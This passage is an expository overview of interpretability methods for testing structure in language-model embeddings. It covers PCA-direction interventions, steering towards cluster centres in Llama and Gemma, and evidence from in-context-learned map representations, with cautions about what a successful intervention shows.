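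For concepts such as temperature and colour, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) keeps enough PCA directions to cover 90% of the variance, calculates how far a chosen point lies from the average, and adds that difference to the embedding of a real prompt. This leaves the other directions unchanged, so the model's input is more natural than if they were all set to their averages. Before intervening on Qwen3-1.7B, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) measures how well a linear model can recover the quantity of interest from different numbers of PCA directions, from 4 to 128. This shows how many directions are needed to hold the information, and the intervention then tests whether the model uses it.

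Clusters can be tested in a similar way. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. To test a region, they moved an embedding *z* part of the way towards its centre μ:

*z*′ = (1 − α)*z* + αμ,

where α is between 0 and 1. In most settings, this steered the model's text towards the region's topic better than features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks embeddings down into many learned directions. The combined score for coherence and topic was typically about twice as high. Shafran and colleagues found the regions in the full embedding space, so their results support clustering there and say little about islands in a t-SNE plot. Successful steering also shows only that moving towards a centre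 changes the text, and not that the model treats each region as a unit.

A model may use a visible structure for one task but not for another. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) placed familiar words such as "apple" and "orange" on an invented map and gave a language model long walks across it. PCA plots of the embeddings came to resemble the map. Changing the embeddings along the plotted directions affected the model's ability to name a valid next step, so the model did use the structure for that task. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models had trouble applying this kind of structure to other simple tasks, even when their embeddings contained it. A successful intervention on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same structure for others.
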